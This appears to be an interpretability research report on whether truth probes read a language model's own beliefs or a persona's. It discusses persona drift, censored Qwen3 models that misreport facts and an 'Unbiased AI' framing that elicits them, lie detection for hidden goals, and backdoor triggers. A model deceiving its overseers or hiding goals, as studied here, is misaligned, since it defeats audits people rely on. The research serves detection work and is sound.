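v = (default assistant average) − (average over roles)

Projecting a reply's activations onto v shows how assistant-like the model is at that point. Models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. One of the conversations that reversed Gemma's truth scores was also about the nature of AI. The models' position depended mostly on the latest user message, which fits with how quickly Gemma's scores swung when it changed sides in an argument.

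The axis also affects behaviour. Pushing Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant's end made it claim a human past when asked to be an economist, including a birth in São Paulo. Lu and colleagues could limit the drift by adjusting activations that fell below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, τ is 5 and h·v is 2, this adds 3v, which raises the projection to 5. Activations already above the threshold don't change. Applying this at several layers cut harmful replies to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

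The axis tracks which persona is speaking, not whether a statement is true. Differences between personas accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax. The network's representation of a fact could therefore stay the same when the persona changes, but these figures don't show that it does. Someone using a truth probe could at least use the axis as a warning that the model has left the persona the probe was trained on.

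### Two answers or one?

The table sorts the main results, including some from earlier experiments, by whether they show two answers coexisting or one displacing the other.

| Experiment | The model's relation to the character | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noor and the milk | Reads about her | Both answers in the same attention head |
| Bob's and Carla's drinks | Reads about them | Information for both stored, one answer retrieved |
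| Truthful and untruthful speakers in invented arithmetic | Continues their text | Both answers recoverable before the reply |
| Bob's faulty rules | Mostly answers as him | Correct answer recoverable when his is wrong |
| Qwen3's supposed errors | Speaks as Qwen3 | Both answers available from the same weights, activations not tested |
| Evil persona's preferences | Speaks as it | Displacement along the direction tested |
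| Chakras conversation | Speaks as the character | Displacement along the direction tested |

The evidence favors the view that a network can represent both answers at once when it reads about a character, and when a small or specially trained model answers as one. The two results in which the character's answer seemed to replace the network's own come from ordinary chat models playing a character, but each shows only that a particular direction changed what it represented. The network might still have represented its own answer along another direction.

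The Darwin role-play is the best evidence that a large model speaking as a character can represent both answers at once. Darwin would accept both natural selection and the aether, but the aether stayed near the false end of the truth probe's scale, so the network still distinguished between the two claims. It is less clear that the network also represented Darwin's acceptance of the aether. A second probe, nearly perpendicular to the first, picked out claims from his era, but it may have been responding to their vocabulary. The chakras conversation doesn't allow the same comparison because it lacks true claims about chakras that the character also accepts.

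## What would show that a decoded belief is the network's own?

An experiment can show that a probe reads the network's own belief only if it includes cases where the network and the default assistant disagree. Most experiments remove such cases at the start. Von Klinski and colleagues, for example, discarded every question that the assistant answered wrongly, because they wanted to know whether probes could recover knowledge that a model has demonstrated but contradicts when playing a role. The filter suits that purpose, but on the remaining questions, the truth, the assistant's belief and, as far as anyone can tell, what the network has learned all have the same label.

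| Statement | Is it true? | Has the network learned it as true? | Does the assistant call it true? | Does the filter keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Earth orbits the Sun" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An error common in the training text | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fact that developers trained the assistant to deny | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A myth in the training text that developers trained the assistant to reject | No | Yes | No | Yes |

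In the last row, the filter keeps the myth because the assistant answers correctly. An experimenter who checks only the assistant's answers would not notice that the rest of the network had learned otherwise.

A probe whose readings stay the same during role-play may still be reading the assistant's beliefs rather than the network's. When the model played a Ptolemaic astronomer, von Klinski and colleagues' probe still ranked modern astronomy above Ptolemaic astronomy. We would expect this if the probe read the network's knowledge, but also if the assistant's opinion stayed active during the role-play.

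For some purposes, the difference between the assistant's beliefs and the network's hardly matters. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will add useful evidence to an audit, from a strong one, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe that reads the assistant's beliefs could add useful evidence, but it could not support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal, with 95% probability" if the assistant and the network might have different beliefs about the goal.

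### An assistant that denies what the network has learned

Models from Chinese developers provide real cases like the third row. Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests, but sometimes answer correctly. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on 90 questions about 12 censored topics and compared the replies with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model's answers.

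One of the best methods tested for getting the truth from the model was to drop the chat format. The model continued a document in which a censored AI gives the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" then gives a better one. It revealed many more of the facts when writing as the "Unbiased AI".

Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false data also detected the false replies well. Asking the censored model to classify its own replies was about as accurate as the probes, and nearly as accurate as using an uncensored judge. So on these topics, the probes' outputs did not simply match what the assistant usually says.

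However, the assistant may not believe what it says. If a model can identify its own replies as false, the assistant seems more likely to be lying than mistaken, and the probes could still be reading the assistant's belief. The assistant's answers also vary between samples, so on many of these questions it has no default belief in von Klinski and colleagues' sense. The evidence would be clearer if the assistant denied a fact every time and judged its denials to be true, while other characters produced by the same network stated the fact correctly.

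### Four standards for a belief

Researchers would need a standard for calling a representation a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. The paper is not about personas, so this report's applications of the criteria to characters are inferences.

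Accuracy requires a probe to be right about statements on which we expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Similarly, someone trying to understand an unknown language assumes that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that a decoded belief is the network's own. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a test of Azaria and Mitchell's method, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the classifiers had trained on other negated sentences. More varied data would help, but they argue it cannot remove the problem. Researchers can only label settled claims, and for those, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. Matching what the default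 assistant would say is another such property.

Judging a probe by its accuracy also favours the network over Aristotle almost by definition, since his belief about the Sun is false. A defender of persona beliefs could reply that a probe for Aristotle's beliefs should match what he thinks, even when he is wrong, and that he is also right about the rain.

Coherence requires a probe to score related claims consistently. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should score alike, and a claim should score opposite to its negation. This test is also too weak, because many properties other than truth are coherent, including being true in an imagined world such as Aristotle's cosmos. Coherence might help with a character whose views contradict each other, like Orwell's Party member. If a probe scored both halves of a contradiction as true, it would more likely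 be reading his beliefs than the network's.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work for every topic. A direction whose sign flips between topics counts as two methods, so Gemma's truth direction failed this standard after the chakras conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement and say that better tools might find a uniform representation where simple linear probes do not.

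If the network has beliefs of its own, one probe should be able to read them whichever character is speaking, just as it should whatever the subject. But one probe might instead read the beliefs of the character who is speaking, much as Gilg and colleagues' preference probe partly followed the evil persona. Success across characters is therefore informative only once we know which labels the probe's outputs match.

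The fourth standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella, but recommends a newspaper instead when researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". That would be evidence that the model relied on the representation when it gave the original advice.

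Such predictions depend on what the model is trying to do, since an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same true belief differently. Having the model write characters makes that goal easier to vary. A simulated Aristotle's belief should guide what he sincerely says. A belief of the network's own should also guide text that does not depend on his opinion, such as a modern astronomer's reply to him later in the same dialogue.

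Some critics reject any attempt to decode a language model's beliefs, on the grounds that the model only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. This answer is convincing, but it leaves open whether a truth-tracking representation belongs to one character or serves all of them.

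### Decoding is not use

A probe can read information that has no further effect on the output. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tests for this in models that make recommendations. The researchers injected a new belief into a model's activations and checked whether its recommendation changed when, and only when, the new belief implied a different one. The recommendations followed the injected belief, while a random vector barely changed them. In the upper layers, a probe could still decode the belief, but changing it no longer steered the model. Another model encoded beliefs but apparently did not use them, since its recommendations matched the prediction only 52% of the time, close to chance.

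When an intervention has no effect, the method may be at fault. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers tried to steer a model towards a different answer and changed none of 400 answers. Because this planned check of their method failed, they drew no conclusion about whether the model used the decoded answer.

An intervention can also change a model's output without showing that researchers have found a belief. If they replace the model's entire state just before it writes a word, the word is likely to change, because that state carries whatever the later layers use. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) therefore separates interventions that change an agent's action at all from those that change it to the intended one. Even inserting a neutral sentence into an agent's reasoning changed its preferred action in 9.6% of cases.

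A causal test therefore needs a case where the method is known to work, a random vector of the same size for comparison, and a prediction of which answers will change and which will not. A failure would still be inconclusive, because the direction that best decodes a belief may not be the one the network uses most. Ying and colleagues found that truth directions specific to one kind of data steered behaviour much better than a general direction, and in Jayabahu's game the better truth probe had less effect on behaviour.

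### Disagreement without lying

A probe that is right when the model is wrong does not necessarily show that the model has a correct belief that its answers don't reflect. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found more ordinary explanations. For GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early models without an assistant persona, it compared the probability each model gave to an answer with a linear probe's estimate that the answer was correct. The table gives the accuracy for GPT-J.

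| Questions | Model's own answers | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false factual claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between model and probe by how confident each was. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the model and the probe do well on different questions. They use "deception" only for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. They put the word in quotation marks and do not claim that such a model intends anything.

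Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. Only the factual claims produced many cases of "deception", and there the probe was often wrong as well. The probe's main advantage was calibration, meaning its confidence matched how often it was right. This is not very surprising, since the probe, unlike the model, had trained on many labelled answers. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the factual claims, though the probe still led by 1.7 points on the web searches.

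The researchers used one prompt format per dataset, and they expect that better prompts would change the results, especially for the factual claims. But their warning still applies to role-play, because a probe that contradicts a character may just be making better use of uncertain information. An experiment about hidden beliefs should therefore use facts that the model states confidently in at least one context.

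### Might the question have no definite answer?

Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers can yet label beliefs and deception reliably. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps us predict its behaviour. On this view, an internal representation may be enough for belief but is not necessary, so a model could have a belief that no probe can find.

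Predicting behaviour from beliefs also requires knowing what the system wants. We can guess what a dog believes about unattended food because we know that it wants food. We are often unsure of both what a language model believes and what it wants. If a man says a shop is closed and then walks there to buy milk, his action reveals what he believes. A chatbot only produces text, so when it contradicts itself, we have no obvious reason to prefer either statement.

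In one of their examples, a user asks a multiple-choice question about modifying a virus, says that the right answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. A label based only on the letter would wrongly count this as deception, because the model openly disclosed what it was doing. Backdoors raise a similar problem. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may still represent that answer as wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

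These difficulties are about finding evidence of the network's own beliefs. A more radical view, close to Andreas's, is that it has none, because a network only has answers that belong to a context. The default assistant and an empty prompt are both contexts. When Qwen3 denies a fact as the assistant and states it as the "Unbiased AI", neither answer is obviously the network's own.

The best reply is that the network's belief could be whatever stays the same across contexts and helps produce all of these answers, rather than any one of them. A single stored fact about the Sun might contribute to a modern astronomer's explanation, a liar's falsehood and a critic's objection to Aristotle. If altering that one representation changed all three texts in the expected ways, attributing the belief to the network would predict its behaviour across contexts, which is the criterion for belief under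 the intentional stance.

Some vagueness would remain, as it does for people. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who has left a keycard at home and definitely believes it is there, but who may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. They do not consider the problems insurmountable, and they expect strategic deception to be identifiable in AI systems in principle, as it is in some animals.

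### A crossed experiment

No experiment has yet separated all the candidate labels at once. The following design would do so with an open model such as Qwen3-32B.

The materials are 200 pairs of statements, each pair made up of a true version and a false one. For half of the pairs, the assistant consistently gives the true answer. For the other half, developers have trained it to misreport. A pair qualifies for this second half only if the assistant gives the false answer in every sample and calls it true when asked to check, while at least two other characters confidently give the true answer. Casademunt and colleagues' results suggest that topics meeting these criteria may be scarce. Fine-tuning on documents that attribute a mistake to Qwen3, as in the experiment on carbonic anhydrase, could produce more.

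Each pair then goes through eight conditions:

- The speaker is a character who would accept the true version, or one who would reject it. The prompt describes the character's life and never mentions the claim, so matching words in the prompt cannot explain the result.
- The prompt asks the character to answer sincerely or to lie.
- The wording makes the true version more probable than the false one, or less. The experimenter checks this by measuring the model's own probabilities.

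This gives 1,600 comparisons. In each, the experimenter prefills both versions in the character's turn and calculates the margin m, the probe's score for the true version minus its score for the false one. A regression then estimates

m = β₀ + β_D·D + β_C·C + β_A·A + β_L·L

where D stands for the default belief, C for the character's belief, A for the prescribed answer and L for likelihood. Each is +1 if it favours the true version and −1 if it favours the false one. The constant β₀ is the part of the margin that follows the truth whatever the other four do.

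If β₀ is 1, β_C is 2 and the rest are 0, the margin is 1 + 2 = 3 for a modern astronomer and 1 − 2 = −1 for Aristotle. The probe inverts for Aristotle even though the truth still raises its score, so testing only Aristotle would miss the truth's effect on the probe.

The experimenter trains the probe once, on other topics and characters, and then freezes its weights, layer and token position. The training data should include true answers that break an instruction, such as those to von Klinski and colleagues' forced-opposite questions, but no topics that the assistant misreports. Truth labels on those topics would train the probe to contradict the assistant's answers, so the training itself would determine the answer to the main question. The experimenter also reports results from refitted probes for comparison.

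A test also needs to control for wording. Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest denials that all read "I do not know the answer." On Llama and Qwen, their three main directions derived from honest and deceptive personas did not score above the range covering 95% of 1,000 random directions, so those probes had mostly tracked how a character talks.

They also built a direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, with the same scripted denials after each. The direction separated the lies from the identically worded honest denials clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. A classifier given only the text could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so differences in topic may have contributed to the separation. The crossed experiment should likewise include some identically worded replies and compare its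 probe with random directions.

For the causal test, the experimenter shifts a true claim's activations along the frozen direction towards "false". Later in the dialogue, several speakers answer questions that depend on the claim but don't restate it. For example, if the claim is that the Earth orbits the Sun, a speaker playing a modern astronomer might have to plan a flight to Mars. Before running the test, the experimenter confirms that the method works on a fact that the prompt states and the model must use. The experimenter also repeats everything with a random vector as a control.

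| What the probe reads | Pattern in the scores | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| The network's knowledge | Follow the truth under every character, even where the assistant misreports | Changes the conclusions of every speaker who relies on the fact |
| The default assistant's belief | Follow the truth on ordinary topics and reverse on misreported ones, whoever is speaking | Changes the assistant's conclusions but not those of speakers who disagree with it |
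| The active character's belief | Change with the character but not with the instruction to lie | Changes that character's conclusions only |
| The prescribed answer | Reverse when the prompt asks for a lie | Changes the next answer but not later conclusions |
| Likelihood | Change with the wording | Changes the choice of words but not the conclusions |

The first row would still be ambiguous, because the network has learned the truth on all 200 pairs. A smaller set of facts on which the training text was wrong or out of date would distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that reads the network's knowledge. If a model's training ended before the 2022 World Cup final, a probe that reads its knowledge should still score "France are the reigning champions" as true. The assistant would make the same mistake, so these facts help only alongside the misreported topics.

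The results might also fit no single row. If β₀ were near zero at every layer, refitted probes also failed to detect the truth, and each shift affected only the character speaking, the context-bound view would describe the network better than any account that says it has its own beliefs.
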